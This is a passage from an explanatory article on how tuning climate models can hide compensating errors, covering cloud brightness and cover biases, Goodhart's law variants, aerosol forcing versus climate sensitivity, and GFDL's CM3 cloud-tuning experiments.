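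Observations alone cannot separate a wrong parameter value from a structural error, as van Beek, Dawson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration*. Statisticians therefore have to add assumptions about what the structural error looks like. Modellers who ignore structural error can get parameter values that are overconfident, physically implausible or different for different datasets, according to *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023).

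### What happens when the climate changes

The model with a cloud cover of 0.30 and a reflectance of 0.40 matches today's reflected sunlight perfectly. Suppose the planet then warms and the warming removes some of the clouds. The table compares the real planet with the model for four invented changes.

| Change, the same in both | Change in reflected sunlight, real planet | Change in reflected sunlight, model |
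|---|---|---|
| Cover falls by 0.04 | −4.1 W/m² | −5.4 W/m² |
| Cover falls by 10% | −4.1 W/m² | −4.1 W/m² |
| Reflectance rises by 0.02 | +2.7 W/m² | +2.0 W/m² |
| Cover falls by 0.04 and reflectance rises by 0.02 | −1.6 W/m² | −3.7 W/m² |

If cloud cover falls by 0.04, the product C × R falls by 0.04 × R. That is 0.012 on the real planet and 0.016 in the model, because the model's clouds are too bright. The model therefore overestimates the loss of reflected sunlight by a third. If cover instead falls by 10%, it goes from 0.40 to 0.36 on the real planet and from 0.30 to 0.27 in the model, and the errors still cancel because the product is 0.108 in both.

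The rule behind this is that the relative change in a product is roughly the sum of the relative changes in its factors:

ΔP / P ≈ ΔC / C + ΔR / R

The model and the planet start with the same P. They continue to agree if warming changes each factor by the same percentage in both, but they generally diverge if it changes a factor by the same absolute amount. Two errors that cancel in the present climate can add up in the response to warming. In the last row of the table, the model loses too much reflected sunlight when cloud cover shrinks and gains too little when the clouds brighten, so its total response is more than twice the real one.

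Today's reflected sunlight doesn't show which row applies, because that depends on how warming removes clouds, a process the model may have wrong. The example also understates the problem by assuming that the model gets the change in cloud cover right. Its numbers are invented, but many real models do simulate clouds that are too few and too bright.

### Overtuning and overfitting

Hourdin and colleagues use the word overtuning for tuning that improves a handful of targets at the expense of unphysical behaviour in quantities or processes that the modellers did not tune. They describe the result as getting some things "right for the wrong reasons", and say that tuning may then be a process of error compensation rather than calibration. In their account, it happens when modellers

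- select parameter values without properly allowing for uncertainty in the observations and for structural error,
- tune to observations of only part of the climate's state, or
- fit details of the record that are natural variability.

They treat overtuning and overfitting as the same thing, but only fitting natural variability is overfitting in the usual statistical sense. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through ten noisy measurements and still miss the eleventh badly, because it has fitted the noise. Statisticians reduce overfitting by collecting more data, and they detect it by testing the curve on data they held back.

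Neither remedy works reliably against compensating errors. O'Hagan's line settles on the wrong efficiency even with unlimited data. The line would fit new measurements between x = 0.1 and x = 4 about as well as it fitted the old ones, and only measurements at greater effort would show that it was wrong. Similarly, the cloud model would pass a test on any decade in which real clouds had a cover of 0.40 and a reflectance of 0.30. Held-back observations help detect a compensating error only if they come from different conditions or measure something else.

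Overtuning can happen by hand as well as by computer. Hourdin and colleagues think that blind trust in an automatic tool may be riskier, because it leaves out the part of an expert's judgement that is hard to put into a formula. But a person can adjust only a few parameters at a time, and the developers of the hybrid ICON found that it helped to change many parameters slightly, which is hard to do by hand. An automatic method therefore finds solutions that a person would miss, including both good ones and ones in which errors compensate.

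### Equifinality

Hydrologists, who calibrate models of rivers and groundwater, use the term equifinality when many different models fit the data acceptably. The term comes from general systems theory and from the study of landforms, where different histories can produce similar landscapes. Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, argues that good fits to the data are usually scattered across the range of possible parameter values, many of them far from the best fit. The best fit also generally changes with the period of data that the modeller uses.

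In Beven's example of compensation, models often predict too little water in the streams after a long dry spell. A modeller who is allowed to correct the rainfall measurements can fix this by increasing the rainfall in the first storms. That may put too much water into the simulated soil, which the modeller can then offset by reducing the rainfall in later storms. The model then fits the stream data better, but the corrections may have little to do with the actual errors in the rain gauges.

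Stricter tests rule out more models but do not necessarily leave only one. Beven describes a 1968 study in which the geophysicist Frank Press generated five million random models of the Earth's interior and tested them against the planet's mass, its moment of inertia, its vibrations and the travel times of earthquake waves. Six passed every test, and Press rejected three of those as implausible.

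Equifinality means that several sets of parameter values fit the observations equally well. If the values have a physical meaning, at most one set can be right, so the others must contain errors that offset each other. A single best fit avoids this ambiguity, which worries Beven, but it may still depend on compensating errors. O'Hagan's line, for example, has a single best slope for each range of data, and that slope is wrong.

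### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Tuning deliberately turns measures into targets, so the law seems to apply.

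Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give a more exact definition: a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. For a climate model, the proxy is the match with the targets, and the goal might be realistic clouds or a reliable response to warming. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways the relationship can break down, and these fit tuning to different degrees.

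In the **regressional** variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. If quality and luck vary equally among the versions of a model, a version that scores two points above average should be only one point above average in quality. This happens in tuning when a version scores best partly because of the weather in a short run. Longer runs reduce the luck, and the higher-scoring version is still better on average. Compensating errors are the same in every run, so this variant does not explain them.

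In the **extremal** variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy tracks the goal under ordinary conditions but not at the extremes, and selection pushes the system to the extremes. Tuning can do this when it drives a parameter beyond the values that measurements support. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of rational agents, relates this variant to the difficulty of extrapolation. A tuned model can fail in a similar way in a warmer climate, where the errors that tuning selected may no longer cancel, but there greenhouse gases create the unfamiliar conditions, not tuning.

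In the **causal** variant, somebody intervenes on the proxy, or on something that affects it, and so breaks the link that made it informative. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes the students' grades, which then no longer measure what the students learned. In an untuned model, realistic clouds would help to produce a realistic radiation balance, so a good balance would be some evidence of good clouds. Once modellers adjust the fall speed of ice until the balance is right, it will be right whether or not the clouds are realistic. Flux adjustment is an even clearer case, because modellers add the missing heat directly. This variant fits tuning best. Even a modeller who understands perfectly what a parameter does loses the evidence by using it to produce the match.

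In the **adversarial** variant, another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Nothing inside a climate model has goals, so this variant cannot explain why errors cancel there, but it could apply to the people who build the models. In its latest assessment, the IPCC gave less weight to models that overpredicted recent warming. *How to judge a model beauty contest?* warns that developers respond to such incentives, much as schools teach to a test. This is a reasonable concern about the future, but the essay does not show that any modelling centre has responded this way.

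### What the target still measures

A tuned target often remains a good measure of itself, so the popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, is misleading here. If a model's radiation balance is right after tuning, the simulated planet does absorb and emit the right amounts of energy, and its temperature will stay steady. But tuning weakens the inference that the model's clouds are right because its radiation balance is, and the inference that it will simulate a warmer climate well because it simulates today's well.

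Whether tuning produces a Goodhart effect therefore depends on the goal. If modellers want a stable temperature, the target is very nearly the goal, so the effect doesn't arise. If they want realistic clouds, the target is only a proxy, and tuning can destroy its relationship to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The model whose reflectance is stuck at 0.40 is an example of the strong form, because every reduction in cloud cover improved the match and made the cover less realistic.

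But tuning can just as easily repair a model. If the modellers start from the same point, with cover and reflectance both at 0.40, but lower the reflectance to 0.30 instead, they again get a perfect match, this time with realistic clouds. In both cases, the match is poor evidence about the clouds. "Goodhart effect" is a fair name for that shared problem, but not for the compensating errors themselves, since only one of the two models has any.

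## Clouds that are too few and too bright

Most real climate models share the invented model's two errors. Their low clouds over the tropical oceans cover too little of the sea and reflect too much sunlight. Climate scientists call this the "too few, too bright" problem. These clouds matter because the water beneath them is dark and absorbs most of the sunlight that reaches it. The simulated response of low clouds to warming also varies between models, which is a major reason why their climate sensitivities differ.

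The reflectance of a grid cell is the average of its cloudy and clear parts. If clouds cover a fraction C, the cell as a whole reflects

R = C × Rc + (1 − C) × Rs

where Rc is the reflectance of the clouds and Rs that of the clear sea. Suppose that Rs is 0.03 and that clouds with a reflectance of 0.15 cover 40% of the cell. R is then 0.078. A model with half as much cloud reaches the same R if its clouds have a reflectance of 0.27.

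Tuning the radiation balance links the two errors. If a model's formulas produce too little low cloud, modellers can make up for the missing reflection by slowing the conversion of cloud water into rain, which brightens the clouds. If the clouds are too bright, modellers can reduce the cover, as in the invented example. Konsta, Dufresne and colleagues (2022), in *Low-level marine tropical clouds in six CMIP6 models are too few*, name this tuning as the main reason why the two errors occur together. They cite earlier papers on tuning to support this but do not test it themselves.

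### What a satellite would see

"Cloud" is defined differently in models and satellite observations. A model stores a cloud fraction for each layer of each grid cell. A satellite detects a cloud only if its instrument is sensitive enough, and a high cloud can hide a low one. Comparing the two directly could therefore show an error where only the definitions differ.

Researchers use a satellite simulator, a program that calculates what an instrument would measure if it flew over the model's atmosphere. *The 'too few, too bright' tropical low-cloud problem in CMIP5 models* (Nam, Bony and colleagues, 2012) describes the steps. The simulator takes the temperature, pressure, cloud water and cloud fraction from a column of the model and divides the column into many narrow subcolumns, each either cloudy or clear at a given height. It arranges the clouds according to the model's assumption about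 how cloud layers overlap. It then computes the instrument's signal for each subcolumn and averages the signals across the subcolumns.

Most of the evidence on tropical low clouds comes from two satellites. CALIPSO carried a lidar, which sent laser pulses downwards and timed their return, so it could detect thin clouds and measure their height. PARASOL measured reflected sunlight. Combining the two gives researchers C and R for the same place and time, so they can solve the equation above for the reflectance of the clouds alone.

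Simulators don't remove every difference. In *Southern Ocean cloud and shortwave radiation biases in a nudged climate model*, Fiddes, Protat and colleagues (2022) used a simulator for a different instrument and got errors in droplet size and cloud water that they considered unrealistically large, so they left out the droplet sizes and took the cloud water directly from the model.

### From CMIP5 to CMIP6

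Researchers had described the problem in earlier generations of models by 2001, before these satellites' data existed. Nam and colleagues looked for it in eleven CMIP5 models, eight of which had run the simulators, over the period from June 2006 to December 2008. Low clouds covered about 30% of the tropics in the observations and less than that in all models but one. For a given amount of low cloud, the clouds were too reflective in all but one of the models with a reflectance simulator. In some models, reflected sunlight increased with cloud cover up to twice as fast as in the observations.

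The two errors did not cancel completely. Tropical clouds of all kinds together reflect about 46 W/m² more sunlight than clear skies would, and every model exceeded this figure. Nam and colleagues also found an offset from high clouds, which trap a lot of heat and so make up for some of the sunlight that the bright low clouds reflect. All the models had too much high cloud, and over the trade-wind region near Hawaii they placed it above low clouds far too often. A model's net energy balance for a region can therefore be more accurate than either its reflected sunlight or its trapped heat.

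Konsta and colleagues repeated the test with six CMIP6 models from France, Britain, Japan and the United States, using runs with observed sea temperatures for 2007 to 2010. They compared daily values instead of the monthly means used by Nam and colleagues. A monthly mean can mix a day of thick, complete cloud with a day of thin, broken cloud, so daily values reflect the behavior of the cloud formulas more directly. Konsta and colleagues kept only cases over tropical oceans in which low clouds made up more than 90% of the cloud cover. These were 35% of the observations and between 27% and 40% of the model output.

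The observed clouds had a median reflectance of about 0.15. The models' medians ranged from 0.25 in the French IPSL-CM6A to 0.40 in the British HadGEM3 and averaged about 0.35. For clouds of uniform water droplets, a reflectance of 0.1 corresponds to an optical depth (a measure of how strongly a cloud blocks light) of about 1.6, and a reflectance of 0.3 to one of 5.5. Most real tropical low clouds are thin, and the models had almost none that were both thin and small.

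The errors in cover were less uniform. Near the eastern edges of the tropical oceans, where sheets of stratocumulus form over cold water, the observed cover was close to 1, but the models averaged about 0.7. IPSL-CM6A was the exception, with complete cover too often. Farther west, where small cumulus clouds dominate, the most common cover was around 0.35 in observations but between 0.1 and 0.2 in most of the models.

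Two relationships in the daily data test the models' formulas better than the averages do. In the observations, clouds that cover more of a cell are also brighter. In three of the models, including HadGEM3 and IPSL-CM6A, this relationship reversed when cover was low, so the smallest clouds were the brightest. The second relationship is between cloud brightness and atmospheric stability, which Konsta and colleagues measured as the difference in potential temperature (temperature corrected for pressure) between the surface and a height of about 3 km. Both the real atmosphere and the models have more low cloud when the air is more stable, but the clouds in all six models became less reflective in stable air, while real clouds become more reflective.

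If warming changes the stability of the tropical atmosphere, these models' projections would change cloud brightness in the wrong direction, even if they changed cloud cover correctly.

A comparison of the same six models and six others with satellite data for 2007 to 2014 confirmed the general pattern. On average, the twelve models had too little low cloud, by up to 30 percentage points in stratocumulus regions and up to 15 in cumulus regions. In all of them, clouds reflected too much sunlight for a given cloud cover, by as much as two to three times. Most also produced stratocumulus too rarely and cumulus too often.

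### Explanations other than tuning

Tuning to the global radiation balance can explain why models reflect roughly the right total amount of sunlight, but it can't easily explain why their smallest clouds are the brightest or why cloud brightness responds to stability in the wrong direction, because the global balance doesn't depend on either. Those faults probably come from the cloud formulas, which contain several known simplifications that would produce them.

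One possible explanation concerns the shape of clouds inside a grid cell. Most cloud formulas assume that a cloud fills the whole depth of each model layer it occupies. Real cumulus clouds are ragged, so the fraction of a layer's area they cover, seen from above, is much larger than the fraction of its volume they fill. A model that ignores this concentrates its cloud water in clouds that cover less sea and reflect more sunlight per unit of area. Konsta and colleagues cite work showing that a more realistic geometry increases the cover and reduces the reflectance. This simplification could therefore cause both errors, which would partly offset each other even before anyone tuned the model.

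Nam and colleagues cite estimates that spreading the water evenly within each cloud makes clouds reflect up to about 10% more sunlight. ICON's developers correct for this simplification. It may also leave too much water in a model's clouds, because rain forms fastest where the water is densest, so patchy clouds rain more readily than even ones. Droplets that are too small would similarly brighten clouds.

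Konsta and colleagues also suggest that the models may simulate too few kinds of low cloud. In reality, an area a few hundred kilometres wide usually contains several kinds, often including thin layers beneath the warmer air that caps them. The models may produce almost nothing but small cumulus. This would explain the missing thin clouds, but their data cannot confirm it.

The Canadian models offer some support for the explanations based on unresolved variation. CanAM4 had an unusually detailed treatment of uneven clouds and overlapping layers, and it overestimated the brightness of low clouds less than the other CMIP5 models did. Its successor, CanESM5, had the smallest error of this kind among the twelve CMIP6 models. This evidence is only suggestive, because the Canadian models differ from the others in many ways.

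If unresolved variation causes the error, finer grids should reduce it. *A First Look at the Global Climatology of Low‐Level Clouds* (Nowak, Dragaud and colleagues, 2025) examined early kilometre-scale versions of ICON and the IFS over five simulated years. Both models reproduced the average reflectance of stratocumulus regions, its seasonal cycle and its relationship to stability, but they still reflected too much sunlight in the trade-wind regions, where the clouds are smaller. That is roughly what one would expect if the remaining error came from clouds too small for even these grids, though the finer models also differ from older ones in their formulas and tuning.

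Modellers may also brighten clouds to offset errors in their timing. A cloud at noon reflects far more sunlight than the same cloud at dusk, so a model whose clouds peak at the wrong hour can absorb too much sunlight even if its average cloud cover is right. *Hidden Warming Effects of Cloud Cycle Errors in Climate Models* (2017) reports that models with a warmer reference temperature tend to have more cloud water, and interprets this as a sign that modellers had thickened clouds to keep the temperature realistic. The relationship is statistically significant, but it could have other causes.

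These explanations don't exclude tuning. Most likely, the formulas produce compact, bright clouds, and tuning then adjusts their number or brightness until the energy budget balances. Separating the two contributions would require comparing the same models before and after tuning, but Nam's and Konsta's teams both studied models that had already been tuned.

### The Southern Ocean

Climate models in CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 overestimate how much sunlight is absorbed around Antarctica. Many clouds there consist of supercooled water droplets, which stay liquid below 0 °C. Developers based most cloud formulas on observations from regions where such droplets are less common, so the models turn too much of this water into ice. The resulting ice clouds reflect less sunlight than liquid ones.

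CMIP5 models had too few clouds over the Southern Ocean, and the clouds they had were too reflective, as in the tropics. The shortage outweighed the excess reflectivity, so the ocean still absorbed too much sunlight. *Cloud Climatologies from Global Climate Models* (Lauer, Bock and colleagues, 2023) compared 35 CMIP5 models with 28 CMIP6 models and found that the problem was much reduced in CMIP6, although stratocumulus regions still had too little cloud.

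Schuddeboom and McDonald (2021), in *The Southern Ocean Radiative Bias, Cloud Compensating Errors, and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, found that the errors had changed sign. In the CMIP6 models they analysed, stratocumulus over the Southern Ocean occurred more often than in satellite observations but was not bright enough. They sorted clouds into types, an approach that Schuddeboom, Varma and colleagues, in *Cluster-Based Evaluation of Model Compensating Errors*, had developed to detect errors that an average hides. The reasoning resembles the equation for a grid cell. If a cloud type occurs with frequency f and reflects an amount r when present, its contribution to reflected sunlight is f × r, and the error in that contribution is

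error = r Δf + f Δr + Δf Δr

where Δf and Δr are the model's errors in frequency and brightness. In the "too few, too bright" problem, the first term is negative and the second positive. For Southern Ocean stratocumulus in CMIP6, the first is positive and the second negative. The sum can be small in both cases.

This is compatible with the improvement that Lauer and colleagues found, because an average over all clouds and many models can move closer to the observations while one cloud type overshoots.

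Schuddeboom and McDonald found that the cancelling errors were much larger than the average error that remained. They also found that, over the Southern Ocean, models with smaller average errors tended to have larger cancelling errors, which they take as a sign that tuning hides faults in the clouds. A correlation across finished models cannot show how any one of them was developed. Still, a modeller who judged models by their average radiation error over this region would tend to prefer those that simulate clouds worst.

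Fiddes and colleagues found a similar problem in a single model, Australia's ACCESS. They kept its winds and temperatures close to the observed weather from 2015 to 2019 so they could compare its clouds with satellite data for the same day and place. Getting the type of cloud right did not reduce the errors. Even where the average radiation error was small, the model could have large errors in cloud cover or in the amount of liquid and ice.

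### Repairing one of the errors

In *Global Climate Impacts of Fixing the Southern Ocean Shortwave Radiation Bias* (2016), Kay, Wall and colleagues corrected one of two offsetting errors in NCAR's model CESM1. They changed the formula for shallow convection so that it released more supercooled water into the clouds. This brightened the Southern Ocean's clouds and removed most of the excess absorption of sunlight there. But the planet as a whole then reflected too much sunlight, so the team retuned the model by making the tropics absorb more. The tropics had been absorbing too little, so this reduced the second error. In the coupled model, the Southern Ocean cooled, the tropics warmed, and the atmosphere and ocean carried more heat towards the poles.

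The repair worked well because the team knew where the opposite error was. If they had restored the balance by dimming clouds that were already correct, they would have replaced one compensating error with another.

The French model shows how difficult it can be to tell these outcomes apart. In *Improved representation of clouds in the atmospheric component LMDZ6A*, Madeleine, Hourdin and colleagues (2020) report that the model simulates low clouds better than its previous version did, and say that they also learned about its structural faults from the work. Its cloud cover in stratocumulus regions is now close to the observations, but part of this agreement comes from a new offset between two errors. The layer of warm air that caps low clouds is too weak in the model, which should reduce the cover, but the cover increases too steeply with the strength of that layer. The developers had also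 tuned the model to satellite measurements of cloud cover and radiation.

Correcting a model's clouds can also change how much it warms. *Impact of a Stratocumulus Scheme on Clouds and Feedbacks in MIROC7* (Hirota, Kawai and colleagues, 2026) describes a new formula that gave the Japanese model more stratocumulus over the eastern subtropical oceans, where earlier versions had too little. Because the model started with more cloud, it lost more as the planet warmed. This added about 0.24 W/m² of absorbed energy per degree of warming and accounted for roughly half of the increase in climate sensitivity from MIROC6 to MIROC7.

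Yet models with larger cloud errors do not consistently have higher or lower climate sensitivity. Schuddeboom and McDonald found no relationship between sensitivity and Southern Ocean cloud errors, and the twelve CMIP6 models showed none for tropical low clouds. Nam and colleagues had suggested why a simple relationship might not appear. They expected overly bright clouds to strengthen a model's low-cloud response to warming in either direction, which would raise sensitivity in some models and lower it in others.

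## Matching past warming with different mixes of sensitivity and aerosol cooling

Greenhouse gases have warmed the Earth since the nineteenth century, and aerosols have offset part of that warming. A model that responds too strongly to greenhouse gases can still reproduce the observed temperature record if its aerosols cool the planet too much, because the two errors cancel. Such a model would project too much future warming, because greenhouse gases are accumulating while many countries are reducing their aerosol pollution.

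Aerosols cool the planet directly by scattering sunlight in clear air, and also by changing clouds, which is called the indirect effect. Cloud droplets form on airborne particles, so a polluted cloud divides its water among more and smaller droplets. These reflect more sunlight and take longer to merge into raindrops, so the cloud may also last longer. The total effect is uncertain. *Recent Advances in the Observation and Modeling of Aerosol-Cloud Interactions* (Michibata, Wall and colleagues, 2025) cites the IPCC's latest estimate of −1.3 W/m² for all aerosol effects together, with a 90% range from −2.0 to −0.6.

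### The energy balance equation

The ocean absorbs part of the energy that a forcing F adds to the climate. The rest escapes to space, because a warmer planet emits more heat. If T is the warming so far and S is the eventual warming for each W/m² of forcing, the extra loss to space is T / S. The ocean's heat uptake Q is then

Q = F − T / S

Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, put the observed warming at 0.7 K and the heat uptake at 0.7 W/m², give or take 0.2. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 W/m², so the climate sensitivity is 3.7 × S, and solving the equation for it gives

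climate sensitivity = 3.7 × T / (F − Q)

A total forcing of 1.8 W/m² implies a sensitivity of 3.7 × 0.7 / 1.1, or about 2.4 K. If aerosols cool the planet by another 0.5 W/m², the forcing drops to 1.3 W/m² and the same warming implies a sensitivity of about 4.3 K. The sensitivity rises faster and faster as the forcing F approaches the heat uptake Q. At a forcing of 0.9 W/m² it would be 13 K, and at 0.7 W/m² or less no sensitivity fits the record. Uncertainty in heat uptake also matters more when the forcing is lower. At 1.3 W/m², it allows sensitivities from 3.2 to 6.5 K.

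The table shows future warming in two invented models. In both, the ocean absorbs 1 W/m² of heat for each degree of warming, which agrees with Knutti's figures for the present, so the warming at any time is F / (1 + 1/S).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing today without aerosols | 2.8 W/m² | 2.8 W/m² |
| Aerosol forcing today | −1.0 W/m² | −1.5 W/m² |
| Climate sensitivity | 2.4 K | 4.3 K |
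| Warming so far | 0.7 K | 0.7 K |
| Warming with a forcing of 6 W/m² and no aerosols | 2.3 K | 3.2 K |

The two models match past warming equally well but differ by 0.9 K in the last row. The gap would keep growing as the ocean continued to warm, until model A had warmed by 3.8 K and model B by 7.0 K.

### Models that agree for different reasons

*Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (Kiehl, 2007) found this trade-off in real models. The total forcing from human activity differed by a factor of two between them, mainly because their aerosol forcing varied threefold. Models with higher sensitivity tended to have smaller total forcing.

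In the same year, Schwartz, Charlson and Rodhe (2007), in *Quantifying climate change*, objected to a well-known figure in the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, in which 58 simulations of the twentieth century by 14 models closely followed the observed temperature. The report put the forcing from human activity between 0.6 and 2.4 W/m², a factor of four, but the simulated warming ranged only from about 0.5 to 1.0 °C, a factor of two. The warming should have had the wider range, because it is roughly proportional to forcing in a given model and differences between models should add to the spread.

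Schwartz and colleagues suggested that either the modellers had not used the full range of plausible forcings or the models with high sensitivity had used low forcings. In either case, they wrote, the narrow range gave "a false sense of the certainty that has been achieved". They wanted models to be run over the full range of forcings. They also suggested giving every model the same forcing, so that any differences in simulated past warming would come from the models. Several of the report's lead authors replied that the critique ignored or misread key findings, according to the climate science blog RealClimate (2007).

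The comparison of ranges does not by itself show that anyone tuned a model to past warming. If each modelling centre had used a mid-range estimate of the forcing, the models would also have spanned a narrower range than the uncertainty in the forcing. Kiehl's correlation is harder to explain by such choices.

Knutti looked for the same correlation in the CMIP3 models, which had supplied the IPCC's figure. Most of these models had no published forcing, so he estimated it from their energy balance. He found a correlation of about −0.5 between sensitivity and total forcing, similar to that in Kiehl's older models, but this explains only about a quarter of the variation. Part of the correlation could also come from the method, because overestimating sensitivity in the energy balance equation makes the calculated forcing too low. This creates a negative correlation even if the true values are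 unrelated.

Ocean heat uptake could also have produced the agreement if models with high sensitivity absorbed more heat, but Knutti found no such relationship in CMIP3. *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback* nonetheless attributes a considerable part of the differences in simulated warming to heat storage and transport, as well as to forcing. It concludes that models generally reproduce the twentieth century well, but for different reasons.

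Knutti tested how much the correlation between sensitivity and aerosol forcing matters by running a simplified climate model many times with different values of each. Compared with runs in which the two were unrelated, a correlation of −0.5 narrowed the spread of simulated temperatures by about 20%. A correlation of −0.8 narrowed it by more than half in the twentieth century and the early twenty-first, but the effect was small by 2100 because greenhouse gases dominated the forcing.

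The match was also questionable because only 7 of the 23 CMIP3 models included the brightening of clouds by aerosols, and only 5 included the longer life of polluted clouds. When Knutti added 0.5 W/m² of aerosol cooling to his simplified model, it no longer matched the observed warming. Adding another 0.5 W/m² cut the simulated warming to about half the observed value. To restore the match with only the first 0.5 W/m² added, he had to raise the average sensitivity by at least 2 K, to 5.2 K.

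Knutti thought the real aerosol effect was most likely small, although he acknowledged that the match might be partly spurious. His explanation assumes that modellers did not use the observed warming to decide which effects to include. Mauritsen and Roeckner later wrote that their institute had long seen little reason to add the indirect effect, because its model's past warming looked reasonable without it. If other centres reasoned the same way, the match is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

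### Knutti's reply

Knutti accepted that sensitivity and forcing were correlated, but rejected the charge of false certainty. He argued that modellers know how much the Earth has warmed, and that this can influence their choices, consciously or not. The simulated warming should therefore count as one of the observations used to build the model, like the extent of sea ice, rather than as a prediction made afterwards. Conditioning models on the observed warming leaves combinations of sensitivity and forcing that together match it, so one should expect a correlation.

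He added that the collection of models does not sample the full uncertainty, so nobody should treat its spread as a proper probability distribution. He also said the main evidence that humans caused the warming is its pattern in space and time, not the models' match to total warming. Researchers let the overall size of that pattern vary when they compare it with models, so an error in a model's total warming does not undermine the conclusion that greenhouse gases are responsible.

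This is a good defence of using past warming, but it gives up the inference that Schwartz and colleagues were criticising. If the models are conditioned on the record, their agreement with it cannot also be an independent test of them. A reader who saw only the IPCC's figure would probably have taken the agreement as such a test. The trade-off also appears without climate models. In 2012 Schwartz estimated sensitivity directly from the observed warming, and the result again depended strongly on the forcing he assumed. His estimates of the warming over several decades ranged from 0.23 to 0.51 K per W/m² of forcing.

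### CMIP5 and CMIP6

The relationship seems to have weakened since then. Mauritsen and Roeckner cite an analysis of CMIP5 that found fewer signs of deliberate compensation than Kiehl had. For CMIP6, Michibata and colleagues report a negative correlation between climate sensitivity and aerosol forcing, and interpret it as compensation that keeps the simulated historical temperatures consistent. Their table of models supports this only weakly. For the 20 models with both values, the correlation is about −0.25, which could easily be chance. It falls to about −0.05 without INM-CM5-0, a model with unusually low sensitivity (1.9 K) and weak aerosol forcing (−0.5 W/m²).

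Even a strong correlation between sensitivity and aerosol forcing would not prove that modellers had chosen the forcing to match the record, because the same cloud properties can affect both. Michibata and colleagues describe one way this can happen. In a model whose clouds contain more liquid water, pollution has more cloud to brighten, so aerosols cool the planet more. The model also has less cloud ice to turn into liquid as the planet warms. Because turning ice into liquid brightens clouds and limits warming, having less ice gives the model a higher sensitivity. So tuning the amount of liquid water could create a correlation even if nobody looked at past warming. Knutti had suggested something similar in 2008.

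The CMIP6 models also vary more in how well they match past warming than one would expect if every centre had tuned to it. Mauritsen and Roeckner note that several models with high sensitivity are too cold in the later twentieth century. But comparing different models cannot isolate the effect of tuning, because they differ in many other ways.

### Three versions of CM3

Golaz, Horowitz and Levy (2013), in *Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model*, avoided that problem by retuning a single model. They started from CM3, GFDL's first coupled model with an indirect aerosol effect, and made one version that warms more, CM3w, and one that stays colder, CM3c. All three versions reached the observed radiation balance, each with a different but plausible combination of cloud parameters. The team ran each version five times from 1860 to 2005.

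The climates of 1981–2000 were nearly indistinguishable, but the warming over the twentieth century was very different:

| Version | Droplet radius at which rain starts | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| CM3w | 6.0 µm | 0.57 °C |
| CM3 | 8.2 µm | 0.22 °C |
| CM3c | 10.6 µm | About 0 °C |
| Observations | | 0.53–0.59 °C |

The indirect effect differed by as much as 1.2 W/m² between versions. Hourdin and colleagues' rule of thumb is that models warm by about 1 K for every 2 W/m² of forcing, so a difference of 1.2 W/m² should change the warming by about 0.6 K, almost exactly the gap between CM3w and CM3c.

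The radius in the table is a parameter in the formula that turns cloud water into rain. Suppose that a cloud contains N equal droplets per cubic metre of air and that rain starts when they reach a radius r. If ρ is the density of water, the cloud must first hold

W = (4/3) π ρ N r³

of water per cubic metre. With 100 droplets per cubic centimetre, this comes to 0.09 g for a radius of 6.0 µm and 0.50 g for 10.6 µm. If pollution adds another 50 droplets, the cloud needs an extra 0.05 g before it rains in the first case and an extra 0.25 g in the second. A larger threshold therefore lets pollution add more water to the clouds, so they reflect more sunlight. The actual formula is more complicated, but tests of the same atmosphere model by GFDL showed that the total human forcing varied in proportion to changes in this threshold, by as much as 50% either way.

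Modellers can't distinguish between thresholds by tuning to today's radiation balance. A higher threshold brightens today's clouds, and modellers offset that by changing other cloud parameters. But aerosol forcing is the difference in radiation balance between today's polluted atmosphere and the cleaner one before industrialization. Two versions of a model can reflect the same amount of sunlight today but different amounts in 1860, when there were no satellites to measure it.

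### Rain that starts too early

CM3w matches past warming best, but its rain appears to start too early compared with satellite observations. *Evaluating cloud tuning in a climate model with satellite observations* (Suzuki, Golaz and Stephens, 2013) tested the three threshold radii against measurements of how warm clouds (those without ice) begin to rain. The better a version matched the temperature trend, the less realistic its rain formation was.

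The test combines a satellite instrument that estimates cloud droplet size and cloud thickness with a satellite radar that responds strongly to larger drops. The researchers sorted clouds by droplet size and examined how the radar signal changed from the top of each cloud downwards. In real clouds, the signal shifts from cloud to drizzle and then to rain as the droplets get larger. The researchers could compare this pattern with the model's, regardless of the temperatures the model simulated. In *Process-oriented evaluation of warm rain process in global models with satellite observations*, Suzuki and Jing (2017) found that several other models also formed rain too quickly, and that the problem remained in some CMIP6 versions.

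Suzuki and colleagues took the contradiction as a sign of compensating errors. If the threshold in CM3c is the realistic one, something else must be preventing that model from warming, though the experiment doesn't show what. The model's sensitivity could be too low, its ocean could absorb too much heat, or another part of its cloud formulas could exaggerate the effect of pollution.

Work on other models supports the last possibility. In many models, all the rain that forms in a time step leaves the atmosphere within that step, so most of it has to form by tiny droplets merging, a process that pollution slows. In real clouds, falling raindrops also collect droplets, and pollution has little effect on this. Some newer models track rain from one step to the next, so it can collect more cloud water. According to Michibata and colleagues, these models can have both a realistic aerosol effect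 and realistic warm rain, while the older approach could not because of compensating errors. In such a case, the fault is in the structure of the rain formula, and changing the formula's threshold can only hide it.

Golaz and colleagues ran these tests after GFDL had finalized the model. The version GFDL submitted to CMIP5 warmed by 0.22 °C and was not the best match to observed warming. The experiment is therefore evidence of what tuning could do to a model's past warming, not of what GFDL had done.

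### A model in which tuning changed little

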